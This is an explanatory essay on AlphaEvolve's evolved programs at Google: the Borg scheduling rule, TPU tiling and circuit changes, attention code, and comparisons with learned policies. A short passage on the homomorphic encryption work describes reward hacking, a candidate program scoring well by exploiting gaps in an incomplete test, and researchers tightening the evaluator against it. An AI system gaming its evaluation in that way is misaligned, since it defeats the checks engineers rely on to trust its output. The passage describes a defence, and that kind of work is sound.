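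In the example, the large machine's half-point lead over the medium one would then not matter if only the medium machine already had the job's software. Avoiding an installation saved a lot of time in 2015, when a typical task took about 25 seconds to start and installing software took about 80% of that time.

Borg also scores only some of the machines. According to Verma and colleagues, it examined machines in random order until it had found enough suitable ones, then took the best of those. It also stored scores and ignored small changes in a machine's free resources, so a score might be out of date. Google needed these shortcuts for speed. Scheduling a cell's whole workload from scratch took a few hundred seconds with them and had not finished after three days without them. An engineer explaining one placement would need to know which machines Borg had considered at the time.

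Borg's designers built a simulator called Fauxmaster, which contained a complete copy of the master's production code. They could load a saved state of a cell into it and step through past scheduling decisions. For debugging a single placement, such a replay may be more useful than a readable formula. The formula becomes useful once the replay has shown which machines were candidates and the engineer wants to know why one outscored another.

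The function also leaves out several things that affect packing. Borg's users can request disk space and disk access as well as CPU and memory, but the function considers only CPU and memory, and a machine that runs out of disk can strand both. The function doesn't use a machine's total size either, so it can't distinguish a small empty machine from a large one that is mostly full. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes point out in *Evaluating job packing in warehouse-scale computing* that a scheduler may need to keep the largest machines for the largest tasks, which would otherwise fit nowhere. If Borg does this, it has to do so outside the published function.

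### Why these terms, and not others?

The function contains no number that could have come from Google's data, although the caption beside it says it is "tailored to Google's workloads and capacity". The formula has no weights to tune and just adds the two shares and the two ratios. The threshold of 3.7 to 1 follows from that addition and required no measurements at Google.

AlphaEvolve must therefore have fitted the function to Google's workloads through the terms it kept. It tried many versions on Google's data, and this one scored well. Spreading jobs out may help because it leaves more machines with usable amounts of both resources, or because Google has many small jobs and few large ones. An engineer can't tell from the function which explanation is right, or whether doubling the ratio terms would have worked better.

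An engineer at Google could remove c + m from the formula and rerun the simulator to see what changes. Because the function is short and its parts are separate, she would know which variants to try. An engineer elsewhere could easily copy the function but would have no reason to expect the same benefit, since her jobs and machines would have different proportions of CPU to memory.

An early version of AlphaEvolve produced this function and wrote only seven lines. FunSearch could also handle programs of that length, so the function is weak evidence of how readable AlphaEvolve's output is when it rewrites hundreds of lines.

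### How Google measured the gain

During the search, a simulator of Google's data centers scored each candidate on historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. The later test on unseen workloads guarded against a rule that worked only on those snapshots. Novikov and colleagues don't report the simulator's scores or describe how it calculated them.

That last detail matters because good packing is hard to measure. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes explain that the obvious measure, the share of a cluster's resources that jobs have claimed, doesn't work because any two schedulers that place all the jobs get the same result, however much useful space each leaves. In one Google cluster, production jobs had claimed 68% of the CPU and 48% of the memory. The researchers filled the gaps with imaginary jobs, each 5% of the size of a typical machine, until no more would fit. Claimed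 CPU rose only to about 80% and memory to 62%. Fragmentation and stranding made the rest useless even for jobs that small, though the figures exclude the lower-priority work that would normally fill some of the space.

For serious comparisons, they favored a method called *cluster compaction*. A simulator removes machines and repacks the whole workload from scratch, repeating this until the jobs no longer fit. The better scheduler needs fewer machines. Each experiment started from a snapshot of a real cluster and used the production scheduler's own code, so the other objectives and constraints stayed in place. The method took about five hours, compared with about 30 minutes for filling gaps.

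Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes acknowledge that a snapshot tests only how well a scheduler packs a set of jobs at one moment, while a real scheduler deals with jobs that come and go. They considered it impractical to replay a long stream of jobs, because simulating four hours of activity in a medium-sized cluster took more than an hour. They accepted snapshots because much of Google's work consists of services that run for months. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether their simulator replayed arrivals or only packed snapshots. If it only packed snapshots, a rule could have done well in the search and still behaved differently as jobs finished at different times.

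The measurements after deployment are therefore the best evidence for the function. Novikov and colleagues report that these measurements confirmed the simulator's results. In a cell of 10,000 machines, about the median in 2015, the average recovery of 0.7% would amount to about 70 machines. Such a gain is worth having at Google's scale. Verma, Korupolu and Wilkes wrote that even a significant improvement in scheduling might bring only a few percentage points, with millions of dollars at stake.

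Google is the only source for the 0.7%. Novikov and colleagues don't explain how they estimated what the old rule would have stranded under the same workload, and they give no margin of error or separate figures for CPU and memory. The 0.7% also can't be compared with the 3–5% that Google reported for its 2015 hybrid, because that was an improvement in packing efficiency over best fit, not a share of the fleet. Google DeepMind's May 2026 impact report lists newer uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's infrastructure but doesn't mention the Borg rule, so the 0.7% still describes the fleet at AlphaEvolve's launch.

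## How were the kernel and circuit changes judged safe to use?

Engineers can trust an evolved program if the surrounding system limits what it can change, an automatic test or proof shows its output is right, or someone has read it and found it sound. Readable code helps mainly with the last of these. In scheduling, Borg's filter kept the placements valid whether or not anyone read the rule. The other three applications combined these safeguards differently, and the table lists each combination as Novikov and colleagues describe it.

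| Application | Limits on what could change | Automatic checks | People's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling heuristic | Only the block sizes; the multiplication stayed the same | Runtime on real TPUs, with half of the matrix shapes kept for evaluation | None reported |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | None reported; a rewrite could have changed the function | Required verification, by unnamed methods | TPU designers validated the change |
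| Attention code | None reported; an edit could have changed the result | Comparison with the original code on randomized inputs | Experts confirmed the final version for all possible inputs |

### Tiling: a bad choice mostly costs time

Suppose a chip multiplies two 8×8 matrices, A and B. Each of the 64 numbers in the result combines one row of A with one column of B. If the kernel computes these numbers one at a time and fetches a row and a column for each, it fetches 16 numbers 64 times, or 1,024 in all. If it computes a 4×4 block of them together, it fetches four rows and four columns, or 64 numbers, and uses each one four times. Four blocks cover the whole result, so the total falls to 256.

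Larger blocks also take up more of the chip's small, fast memory, which has to hold the rows, the columns and the results.

| Block of results | Numbers fetched | Numbers held in fast memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 2×2 | 512 | 36 |
| 4×4 | 256 | 80 |
| 8×8 | 128 | 192 |

If the fast memory holds 100 numbers, 4×4 is the best block size in the table, but it suits 10×10 matrices poorly because the kernel needs nine blocks, which cover 144 positions when the result has only 100. Blocks of 5×5 fit exactly but need room for 125 numbers. Fetching half of each row and column at a time reduces that to 75. A tiling heuristic therefore chooses three sizes, two for the block of results and one for how much of each row and column to fetch at a time. On a real TPU, the best sizes also depend on the shapes the multiplication unit handles best, the memory that neighboring operations need,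 extra operations built into the kernel, and compiler quirks.

The kernel multiplies A by B whichever block sizes the heuristic picks, which is why Novikov and colleagues can say that correctness holds "by construction". This guarantee requires the kernel to work for every block size the heuristic might return. If the kernel mishandled the leftover strip at the edge of a 10×10 matrix, a new heuristic could expose a fault that the old one never triggered.

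A kernel can also be correct without matching the original's output to the last digit. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, but adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. Changing how much of each row the kernel fetches at once can reorder the additions in this way, whether AlphaEvolve or a human expert makes the change.

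Since the limits ensured correctness, the evaluator only had to measure speed. Google automatically collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users. AlphaEvolve tuned the heuristic on half of these shapes, and Google used the other half to test whether the gains carried over. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, so candidates could not exploit errors in a simulator. The test covered only shapes like those in use at the time, so a future model with very different matrices might gain less.

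The 23% average speedup is consistent with the 1% cut in Gemini's training time if this kernel took up about 4 or 5% of that time. The exact share depends on whether the speedup means 23% less time or 23% more work in the same time. Novikov and colleagues don't give results for individual shapes, so the kernel may have become slower on some of them. They also don't say whether the 23% is an average over all the shapes or only those kept for evaluation.

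The white paper gives the 23% gain as an average "across all kernels", while Google DeepMind's launch post applies it to one "vital kernel in Gemini's architecture". "All kernels" probably means a single kernel at all the tested shapes, since the white paper introduces the work as tuning for one kernel. The two launch documents also differ on whether AlphaEvolve saved engineers months or weeks of work, and neither explains the basis for its figure. The saving in engineers' time is therefore much less certain than the saving in computing time, even though it is a large part of Google's case for the heuristic.

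Google hasn't published the heuristic, so outsiders can't tell how long it is or whether an engineer could follow it. Its safety didn't depend on readability, because an engineer who distrusts a block size can time the kernel with another one, and the worst likely outcome of a bad choice is a slow multiplication or a kernel that fails to run.

### The circuit: which bits are unnecessary?

AlphaEvolve had far more freedom with the circuit than with the kernel, because rewriting the Verilog can change the circuit's output. Its task was to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing what the circuit does. Its rewrite removed unnecessary bits.

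Removing bits from a circuit can be harmless, as a small multiplier shows. If a circuit multiplies two signed 4-bit numbers, each between −8 and 7, the products run from −56 to 64. An 8-bit signed number can hold −128 to 127, so if the circuit stores the product in ten bits, the top two only repeat the sign. A designer can remove them, along with the wires and logic that feed them, without changing the stored value.

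Removing a third bit would make the circuit wrong for only one of the 256 possible pairs of inputs. Seven bits can hold −64 to 63, which covers every product except −8 × −8, where the circuit would return −64 instead of 64. In the same design with 16-bit inputs, the fault would affect one pair in about 4.3 billion, and a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding it. A designer who read the Verilog would see only that one number was one bit shorter, and could easily approve the change.

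Reading is therefore weak protection against this kind of mistake, even when the change is short and in a familiar language. Chip designers can use a stronger method, *formal equivalence checking*, in which software tries to prove that two circuits give the same output for every possible input. Novikov and colleagues write that the final proposal had to pass "robust verification methods", which they don't name, and describe the result as functionally equivalent to the original. They also report that TPU designers validated the change, but don't say whether the designers read the code, ran tools on it or did both.

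Synthesis tools, which simplify a circuit without changing its function, independently found the same saving later in the design process. This is further evidence that the bits were unnecessary, but it also makes the rewrite less valuable, since the finished chip might have had the same saving without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues argue that improving the source code early in the process still helps, but they give no figures for area or power, which AlphaEvolve was meant to reduce.

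Google's engineers had saved hardware in a similar way on an early TPU. Jouppi, a Google engineer who worked on the chips, explained in a 2025 talk that they could feed the multipliers shorter numbers, keep all the bits of each product and still get "identical results" to existing software. The engineers devised that change themselves, so they knew from the start why the bits could be removed. With AlphaEvolve's rewrite, the designers had to work out why the removal was safe or have a tool prove that it was.

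### The attention code: experts check every possible input

The attention code had the weakest limits and needed the most human work. Google writes its attention kernel in Pallas, a language for programming accelerators, and a compiler translates it in stages into increasingly detailed intermediate code. AlphaEvolve edited that intermediate code, which the compiler had already heavily optimized.

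The evaluator compared each edited version with the original on randomized inputs. This catches most mistakes, but it can miss a fault that appears only on inputs the random generator rarely produces. For example, attention gives each word a weight by taking the exponential of a score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Standard code first subtracts the largest score from all of them, which keeps the exponentials small without changing the weights. If an edit removed the subtraction to save time, it would pass every test that used scores between −5 and 5, because the weights would be the same as before. But on scores of 100 and 99, which should give weights of about 73% and 27%, both exponentials would be too large for the usual 32-bit format, and the code would divide infinity by infinity.

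Perhaps for this reason, Google had experts confirm that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, in addition to running the random tests. Nobody can run every input, so the experts must have reasoned about the code themselves or used tools that do so. The white paper doesn't specify their method, how long it took, or how much rounding error still counted as correct.

The white paper reports speedups of 32% for the kernel and 15% for the steps around it, but both figures apply to a single configuration, so they don't predict the gain for other models. The launch post gives a more precise figure for the kernel, but only as a maximum ("up to a 32.5% speedup").

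Of the applications Google announced, this one fits the argument from readability least well. Engineers don't normally edit this code, and a language model had rewritten it. People still had to study it closely, because neither the system's design nor the tests could guarantee that it was correct. Because the program was code, the experts had explicit steps to reason about, which helped. But this is the least readable program in the white paper, and the only one for which Google reports that people checked every case, so code can be readable without anyone having read it carefully.

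### An incomplete test of an eight-row table

A later paper, *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, shows more clearly how such checks work in practice. Researchers at Google and the Georgia Institute of Technology used AlphaEvolve to speed up programs that compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. One of their evaluators encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate program on them, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer.

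An early version of the tests didn't cover every value in the program's lookup table, which has three input bits and therefore only eight rows. The researchers changed the evaluator to check every value. They present the change as protection against *reward hacking*, in which a program scores well by exploiting a gap in the test, though they don't say that a candidate had exploited this gap. Checking all eight rows is easy once someone notices the omission, but nobody can test every possible input to an attention kernel.

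The researchers also had a programmer review the best program before merging it into the library. They would like to reduce this work with software that proves the new program equivalent to the old one, but the encryption paper calls that "an unsolved research problem". Circuit designers can already buy such tools for many circuits, but for kernels a person still has to check for what the tests miss.

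Some of this code is public, unlike the tiling heuristic, and the most effective change is very easy to read. The original program converted certain numbers to 8-bit integers before multiplying them. AlphaEvolve deleted the conversion, which cut the running time nearly in half, from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds. The deletion is safe because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and their original 16-bit format can represent them exactly.

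A reviewer can quickly understand the deletion, but she can't approve it without knowing that range, which depends on an earlier step of the encryption method. If someone later changed that step so that it could produce 257, the 16-bit format would round that value to 256 and the multiplication could give a wrong result, with no sign of the problem in the edited line. She can trace the limit to its source in the public code, and a comment or an automatic check on the range would help prevent mistakes in later edits.

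### Jeff Dean's counterintuitive circuit

In Google DeepMind's May 2026 impact report, Jeff Dean praised a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit. Such a circuit raises the question of whether a proof can replace understanding. The report doesn't say what the circuit computes, how much area or power it saves, or how Google verified it.

Google's other public accounts of its new chips add little. In April 2026, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced two eighth-generation TPUs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running finished models. His announcement, *Our eighth generation TPUs*, covers their memory, networking and power use but doesn't mention AlphaEvolve or any circuit that AI designed. In August, Google's engineers presented the chips at Hot Chips, a processor design conference, where one of their slides was titled "TPUs Build TPUs". ServeTheHome's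 *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that AI models reduced the power use of the TPU 8t and saved area on parts of both chips, which left room for more computing cores. The article doesn't name any circuit, give figures or say whether the AI was AlphaEvolve. Dean's "next-generation TPUs" may be these two chips or later ones.

Without details, nobody outside Google can tell what was counterintuitive. A design can be surprising because it is hard to see why it gives the right answer or why it is efficient. In one example from the encryption work, only the efficiency is surprising. AlphaEvolve split one array of numbers into two smaller ones, which plainly leaves the numbers unchanged, and the program ran 1.31 times as fast because the compiler happened to handle the smaller arrays better. The encryption researchers call such gains "non-intuitive". An engineer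 could accept that change without understanding the compiler, because she can see that the result is the same and measure the speed.

If it is surprising that Dean's circuit is correct, its designers need a proof or something close to one. Relying on this is reasonable for an arithmetic circuit, because the specification can be very short, such as "the output is the product of the two inputs", and proving equivalence with a trusted older circuit covers every case. A designer with such a proof has better grounds for trusting the circuit's answers, even if the circuit is baffling, than one who has only read it and found it clear. The seven-bit multiplier would look fine to a designer who had only read it. People still have to read the specification and the setup of the proof, but these may be much shorter than the circuit.

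Verification can't replace readability for the scheduling rule. Google can specify what makes a placement valid, and Borg's filter enforces it, but nobody can specify the best placement for jobs that haven't arrived yet. Engineers can only measure how well a rule has done so far and judge how it will behave when the workload changes. Being able to read the rule helps them make that judgment, so it makes sense that Google cited readability for the scheduler and verification for the circuit.

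A proof also covers only what its specification includes. Two circuits can give identical answers but differ in power use or speed. In encryption, such differences can be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to infer a secret from how long a computation takes. The encryption researchers cite these *side-channel* attacks as one reason for caution about code from language models. TPU designers would have to check timing and power separately, as they would for a human-designed circuit.

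The designers of the next chip inherit the circuit too. If they want it to accept longer numbers, the bits that were unnecessary may become necessary, as in the encryption program. Rerunning the proof would expose the mistake and might give them an input on which the circuit fails. To repair it, they would have to work out why the original design was right, go back to the older version, or run AlphaEvolve again.

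## Would a neural policy have been harder to deploy?

Google's white paper gives too little detail to say how hard the rejected neural policy would have been to deploy. It leaves out the policy's design and score, how long the policy took to choose a machine, how it failed and how much engineering work it needed. The evolved code also performed better, so Google never had to choose between performance and readability. Google's other systems are better evidence, because the company has put several learned models into production, including one inside Borg.

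### AlphaZero's trials on Borg

The rejected approach may have grown out of AlphaZero, DeepMind's reinforcement learning system for board games. Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (June 2023) described "experimental trials" of AlphaZero on Borg. According to the post, Borg's hand-written rules had to suit every mix of work, while AlphaZero could create separate rules for different mixes. In the trials, AlphaZero cut the proportion of underused hardware in the data center by up to 19%.

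The dates fit, since Google had the evolved rule in production by the spring of 2024. Kohli also mentioned DeepMind's game-playing agents when he explained why engineers wanted code for scheduling. But neither the post nor the white paper connects the two projects, and Google may have tried a different network later. Engineers would have had a neural policy to debug only if AlphaZero's network placed each job itself, and the post is unclear about whether it would have done that or produced rules for Borg to apply.

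The 19% can't be compared directly with the evolved rule's 0.7%, because it is a cut in underused hardware, not a share of the whole fleet. If 3.7% of the fleet was underused, a 19% cut would free about 0.7% of the fleet, the same as the evolved rule. If 5% was underused, it would free 0.95%, and if 20% was, 3.8%. Google DeepMind doesn't give the starting proportion or define "underused", which could mean stranded capacity or capacity that jobs had claimed but left idle. The 19% is also the best result from a trial, while the 0.7% is an average across the fleet. We therefore can't tell from these two figures whether the code performed better, as the white paper states.

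### The practical case for code

Borg already ranks machines with a scoring function, so engineers could replace the old function with the evolved one without changing the rest of the scheduler. The new function uses four numbers that Borg already has and does a handful of divisions and additions. It doesn't depend on a model server that could fail or respond slowly. Any change to it appears in review as a few altered lines, which an engineer can undo by restoring the old ones.

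A neural policy needs more support than the evolved rule. Engineers have to collect training data, maintain the training software, store the weights and check each new version. If the workload changes, they may have to retrain the network, and the new weights could alter decisions unrelated to the problem. Refitting the evolved rule would also require up-to-date workloads, a simulator and another AlphaEvolve run, but engineers could keep using the old rule in the meantime, which requires none of these.

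Some neural networks take much more work than others to connect to existing software. *The Next 700 ML-Enabled Compiler Optimizations* (2023) describes connecting four learned models to LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. Some needed only small changes to how they communicated with the compiler, while others required a redesign of the original framework.

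This makes a good case for choosing code over a large network on a separate server. The case is weaker against a small model built into the scheduler, which is how Google deployed its learned predictor in Borg.

### A learned predictor inside Borg

Google's predictor estimates how long virtual machines will run. *LAVA* reports that 88% of them last less than an hour, but the rest use 98% of the resources. A single long-lived virtual machine can keep a physical machine occupied for weeks, and Google needs empty machines for maintenance and for very large customers' requests.

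The predictor updates its estimates as a virtual machine runs. In one example from *LAVA*, the expected lifetime at the start is 0.2 days. If the virtual machine is still running after a day, its expected remaining lifetime rises to four days, and after a week it rises to ten.

A scheduling rule called NILAS uses these estimates. Suppose a new virtual machine should run for three hours, and Borg can put it on machine A, which should become empty in five hours, or machine B, which should become empty in 1 hour and 50 minutes. Putting it on A wouldn't delay when A becomes empty, so NILAS gives A a penalty of 0. Putting it on B would keep B occupied for 70 minutes longer, so NILAS gives B a penalty of 2. Borg therefore chooses A, provided the two machines tie on every higher-priority objective.

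An engineer can see from the rule that Borg avoided B because of the 70 minutes, but can't easily see why the model predicted three hours.

NILAS is one of the project's three algorithms and the only one that Google reported using in production. One of the others has the same name as the project, LAVA, which makes the paper's claims about deployment easy to misread.

| Algorithm | What it does | Evidence |
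|---|---|---|
| NILAS | Avoids placements that would keep a machine occupied for longer | In production since early 2024 for one family of virtual machines, with 4 percentage points more empty machines |
| LAVA | Fills gaps with virtual machines that should end at least ten times sooner than the machine's long-lived ones | Simulation only, with about 0.4 points more empty machines than NILAS |
| LARS | Moves the longest-lived virtual machines first when Google clears a machine | Simulation only, assuming perfect knowledge of lifetimes, with about 4.5% fewer moves |

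NILAS also reduced stranded processor capacity by about 3% and stranded memory by about 2% in a single pilot group of machines. The margin of error was wide, and the processor reduction could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 5.5%.

The team first considered running the model on separate servers. Worah and Maas (2025) explain in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* that those servers would have run on Borg's scheduling system. If the servers had failed, the scheduler could have failed too, when Google needed it to restart them. The engineers avoided this circular dependency by compiling the model into the Borg program.

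This also made the model fast. A typical prediction takes 9 microseconds, 780 times faster than in a Microsoft system that uses separate servers. If Borg needed 100 predictions to place one virtual machine, making them one after another would add less than a millisecond, compared with about 0.7 seconds at the Microsoft system's speed.

Because the model is built into Borg, Google tests and rolls out each new version with the scheduler's code, starting with a small part of the fleet. A learned model built in this way can have low latency, need no separate server and follow an ordinary release process, so these advantages are not unique to code.

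The model still needs retraining about once a month because its accuracy drops as customers' workloads change. The project began in 2020 and reached production in early 2024, and *LAVA* reports that most of that time went into deployment. This supports the view that learned systems are harder to deploy, although Novikov and colleagues don't say how long deploying the evolved rule took.

*LAVA* is also independent evidence of Google's concern about interpretability. The paper says models had to be "interpretable and explainable" before Google would accept them in production. But the model that met this requirement consists of 2,000 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the virtual machine with up to 32 nodes. Nobody could work through all of them by hand. The paper's main evidence about how the model works is a ranking of its inputs by importance, which helps explain its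 general behavior but not a particular estimate.

The team had started with a lookup table, which was much easier to read. It showed, for each kind of virtual machine, what fraction was still running at each age. The table did badly at identifying virtual machines that would last more than a week. Only 38% of those it picked out lasted that long, and it found only 38% of all those that did. The trees and a neural network were each right 99% of the time, but the trees found 70% of the long-lasting machines and the neural network found 58%.

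Google therefore gave up the most readable model to get better predictions. The trees it chose were still easier to explain than the neural network, and they were also more accurate. The evolved scheduling rule was likewise easier to explain than a neural network and performed better.

### Neural networks that make the decisions

Google has also deployed reinforcement learning where a neural network's decisions directly affect the product. Kahn (2022) reported in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* that YouTube had begun compressing videos with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, which reduced the data it had to stream by 4% on average with no noticeable loss of quality. Poor compression would waste data or make a video look worse, which is less serious than a fault in the system that runs every other program in a data center.

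Reinforcement learning can also produce code. AlphaDev, another relative of AlphaZero, searched for faster sorting programs, and Google DeepMind added the results to LLVM's C++ standard library. Users of that library run ordinary code, without a neural network. So searching with reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily leave engineers with a network to maintain.

MLGO, a neural policy for LLVM, is a closer parallel to the rejected scheduler. It decides when to *inline* a function, which means copying the function's code into the place that calls it. If a program calls a 100-byte function from one place, inlining can make the program smaller, because the compiler can delete the original function and the call. But if the program calls it from ten places, inlining could add hundreds of bytes, unless the copies can be simplified. The best choice also depends on what the compiler does afterwards,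 so engineers traditionally wrote long heuristics to decide when to inline.

*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin et al., 2021) replaced that heuristic with a network that takes 11 numbers, such as how many places call the function, and outputs whether to inline the call. The compiler checks separately whether inlining is allowed, much as Borg filters out unsuitable machines, so a bad output can make a program larger or slow to compile but not incorrect. A hard limit on program growth prevents the worst cases.

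The network added only 115 kilobytes to the compiler, less than 0.1% of its size, and about 1% to compile time. It made the code of a large search application 3.7% to 5.9% smaller than the old heuristic did, depending on how Trofin and colleagues trained it. The version with the largest reduction took about 150 hours to train on 488 parallel workers. Another, which made the code about 5% smaller, took about 12 hours on 100 workers.

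Trofin and colleagues chose not to make their policy understandable. They argued that a person can maintain a rule with only so many inputs and combinations of inputs, while a network can use more and so make better decisions. This is a serious argument against readable code, because limiting a program to what people can follow may also limit how well it performs.

Trofin and colleagues expected that when the network made a bad decision, an engineer would add the case to the training data and retrain. If that failed, she would look for an input that the network lacked, then ask a machine learning expert for help. In an emergency she could return to an earlier network or use the old heuristic for the affected part of the program, but she couldn't adjust a threshold as she could in hand-written code. They expected retraining to cause fewer new problems than editing a heuristic, since the old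 examples would still be in the training data, but acknowledged that they had little experience with such repairs at the time.

Google later kept using an MLGO network without retraining it. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the network as about two years old. The table compares the network with the two additions to Borg.

| | Evolved scheduling rule | NILAS | MLGO |
|---|---|---|---|
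| What makes the decision | Code | Code, using a model's estimate | A neural network |
| Where it runs | In Borg | In Borg, including the model | In the compiler |
| Retraining | None | About once a month | None for about two years |
| What a reviewer sees after an update | Changed lines | Changed lines in the rule, or a new set of trees | A new file of weights |

So a small network can be fast, compact and easy to release without being readable. If every layer is fully connected, the smaller MLGO network has only about 1,300 weights, so a similar one in Borg could probably score a machine in a few microseconds or less. Borg's engineers would still have had trouble reviewing an update. Trofin and colleagues note that comparing two versions line by line, as reviewers usually do, doesn't work well for weights, so a reviewer would have to rely on tests.

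The network that Google rejected for Borg may have been much larger than this. AlphaZero looks many moves ahead when it plays a game. If the scheduler had done the same for every job, speed could have been a serious problem, but Google hasn't said whether the scheduler worked this way.

### Evolved code against the neural inliner

Chen and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write a new inlining rule and compared it with Google's neural network. Their system, Magellan, prompts a language model to write C++ code, rebuilds the compiler with that code and measures the size of a program the compiler produces. In some runs, separate software also tunes the numbers in the rule. The team included Mircea Trofin, who had worked on MLGO, and people who had worked on AlphaEvolve.

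Across more than ten programs that Google uses in production, the evolved rule reduced size by an average of 8.79% relative to LLVM's standard rule, compared with 8.52% for the network, though the network did better on some programs. In a separate test on four monthly versions of the search application, the evolved rule matched or slightly beat the network each time.

This comparison scores both the code and the network, which the white paper on Borg doesn't do. It weakens the argument that readable rules must perform worse, at least for this task. But it doesn't show that code is better than a network in general, because the two also differed in other ways. The network was about two years older, and the original MLGO training measured separate pieces of the program, while Magellan measured the finished program.

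The evolved rule could also use more information. Magellan reduced the size of the search application by 4.27% when Chen and colleagues restricted it to the kind of inputs prepared for the network, and by 5.23% when they let it look up anything in the compiler. A new network with the same information might also have improved. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what makes evolved code competitive with neural policies.

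Chen and colleagues prefer code mainly because it is easier to deploy. Connecting a neural network to each new part of a compiler can be slow and expensive, while engineers can ship and maintain an evolved rule in almost the same way as human-written code. The evolved rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's standard one. Chen and colleagues caution that the standard rule does more, and that an evolved rule doing all of it might be just as long. They also don't report that Google has replaced the network with the evolved rule.

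The published code is fairly easy to follow. It inlines any function with fewer than 10 instructions, unless a programmer has forbidden it. It also inlines most functions of up to 150 instructions that have only one use. For other functions, it adds up a complexity score and compares it with a threshold. Comments explain most steps, although several begin with "Crazy Idea", which doesn't explain why the idea worked.

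The code also contains a latent bug that adjusting it could trigger. The threshold starts at 25. The rule subtracts 20 if a programmer has marked the function to be kept small, and another 5 if the function has more than five blocks of code, which leaves exactly zero. To prevent a negative threshold, the code takes the larger of zero and the result of each subtraction. But it stores the threshold as an *unsigned* integer, which can't hold negative numbers, so a subtraction that should give −1 gives 4,294,967,295 instead. Because that number is larger than zero, the code keeps it as the threshold.

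If an engineer raised the second penalty from 5 to 6, the compiler could start inlining certain large functions everywhere they are called. This would affect only functions without arguments, because the rule adds points for each argument, which would bring the threshold back to a normal size. The programs would still be correct, but they could become much larger. An engineer who noticed the problem could fix it by changing how the code stores the threshold. A neural network would have no single number to fix, although an engineer also couldn't have caused this particular fault in one by adjusting a penalty.

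### Facebook gave up some performance for a simpler rule

Facebook made the trade-off that Google's scheduling choice leaves open. A video player downloads a video in short pieces and chooses the quality of each one. If the quality is too high for the connection, playback stalls while the player waits for data. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes ABRL, a system in which Facebook trained a policy to make this choice.

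When the researchers plotted the policy's decisions, they found an almost linear relationship with two measurements, connection speed and the amount of video already downloaded. They therefore fitted a simple formula to the policy and prepared the formula for deployment. An engineer can see from such a formula how much an extra second of downloaded video affects the choice. The simplification made the average stall rate 0.8% worse, which the researchers accepted in return for "full interpretability for human engineers".

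In a week-long test with more than 30 million viewing sessions, ABRL improved average video quality, measured in data per second, by 1.6% and reduced stalls by 0.4% compared with Facebook's existing rule. On poor connections, quality improved by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. If the test used the simplified version, and the 0.8% loss would have been the same there, the original policy could have reduced stalls by about 1.2%. Facebook would then have given up about two-thirds of the possible reduction to get a rule its engineers could check.

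This worked because the policy had learned something simple. If its decisions had depended on complicated combinations of many measurements, a formula with two inputs would have lost more of the benefit. A neural scheduler for Borg might or might not have been easy to simplify. Google could have found out by fitting a short rule to the scheduler's decisions and comparing the two in the simulator.

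## Does readable code help people find faults?

Facebook accepted slightly more stalling in return for a formula its engineers could check. Google's argument for its scheduling rule also depends on people finding faults in programs they can read. But Google has published no study of engineers reading evolved programs, debugging them or predicting what they will do. The closest evidence comes from researchers who read their own evolved code, programs that anyone can inspect, and experiments on simpler models.

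### Researchers reading evolved schedulers

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied evolutionary code search to 11 problems in computer systems, mostly with OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve. They report that they readily understood the evolved solution in every case study. They attribute this partly to the code being short, since often only the core of a scheduler or load balancer needs to evolve. They leave readability across several components to future research. Nobody tested their understanding, and they were specialists reading solutions to problems they had chosen.

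In one case they learned something they could use elsewhere. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, for 60% to 90% less than the normal price, but can take them back at any time. The job then has to move to another machine, which takes time to set up. The best published rule for jobs with deadlines, Uniform Progress, compares the work done so far with a steady pace. If a job needs 10 hours of computing within 20 hours, it should have done 4 hours of work after 8 hours. If it has done only 3, the rule has it use any available spot machine, even one that will last only 12 minutes and take 10 minutes to set up.

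Cheng and colleagues found that the evolved program avoids this trap. When a job has time to spare, the program skips spot machines that look short-lived, a strategy they call "selective waiting". It saved 7% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 16.7% more on individual workloads. Another engineer could add selective waiting to a different scheduler without copying any code. FunSearch's mathematicians also learned ideas from evolved programs, but that is different from finding mistakes in them.

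Reading the code also kept Cheng and colleagues from claiming too much. On a problem about ordering database transactions, OpenEvolve started from random orderings and arrived at the best rule in the literature. The researchers recognized the rule and concluded that the language model had probably seen it in training. From the score alone, they would have known only that the program performed as well as the best known method.

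*Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper by the same group on these problems, describes a second evolved program for spot machines, which judges reliability by how long machines stayed available in the past. They say it uses percentiles of these periods so that one unusually long period has little effect. This is true of most of the published listing, but when a job with time to spare is on a normal machine, the program uses the longest past period to decide whether to switch back to a spot machine.

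Suppose spot machines usually last 10 minutes but one once lasted six hours. The percentiles stay near 10 minutes, but the longest period is six hours, so the program could keep moving jobs to machines that soon disappear. The listing is abbreviated, and the full program may discard old periods. Still, a reader can quickly see the problem, which the researchers don't mention in their summary.

They made a similar mistake about another program, which shows that experts can recognize a technique in evolved code and still be wrong about what it achieved. They recognized part of the program as Hamilton's method, an old way of dividing seats in Congress among the states, and credited the method with contributing to a 13-fold speedup. But the paper attributes that speedup to a program from a different evolutionary system.

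### Using the code to find a hard test case

An engineer who reads a program can also work out which inputs are likely to cause trouble. Both papers include an evolved program that places *experts*, subnetworks within some large language models, on graphics processors. Each processor should get a similar amount of work, because the others may have to wait for the busiest one.

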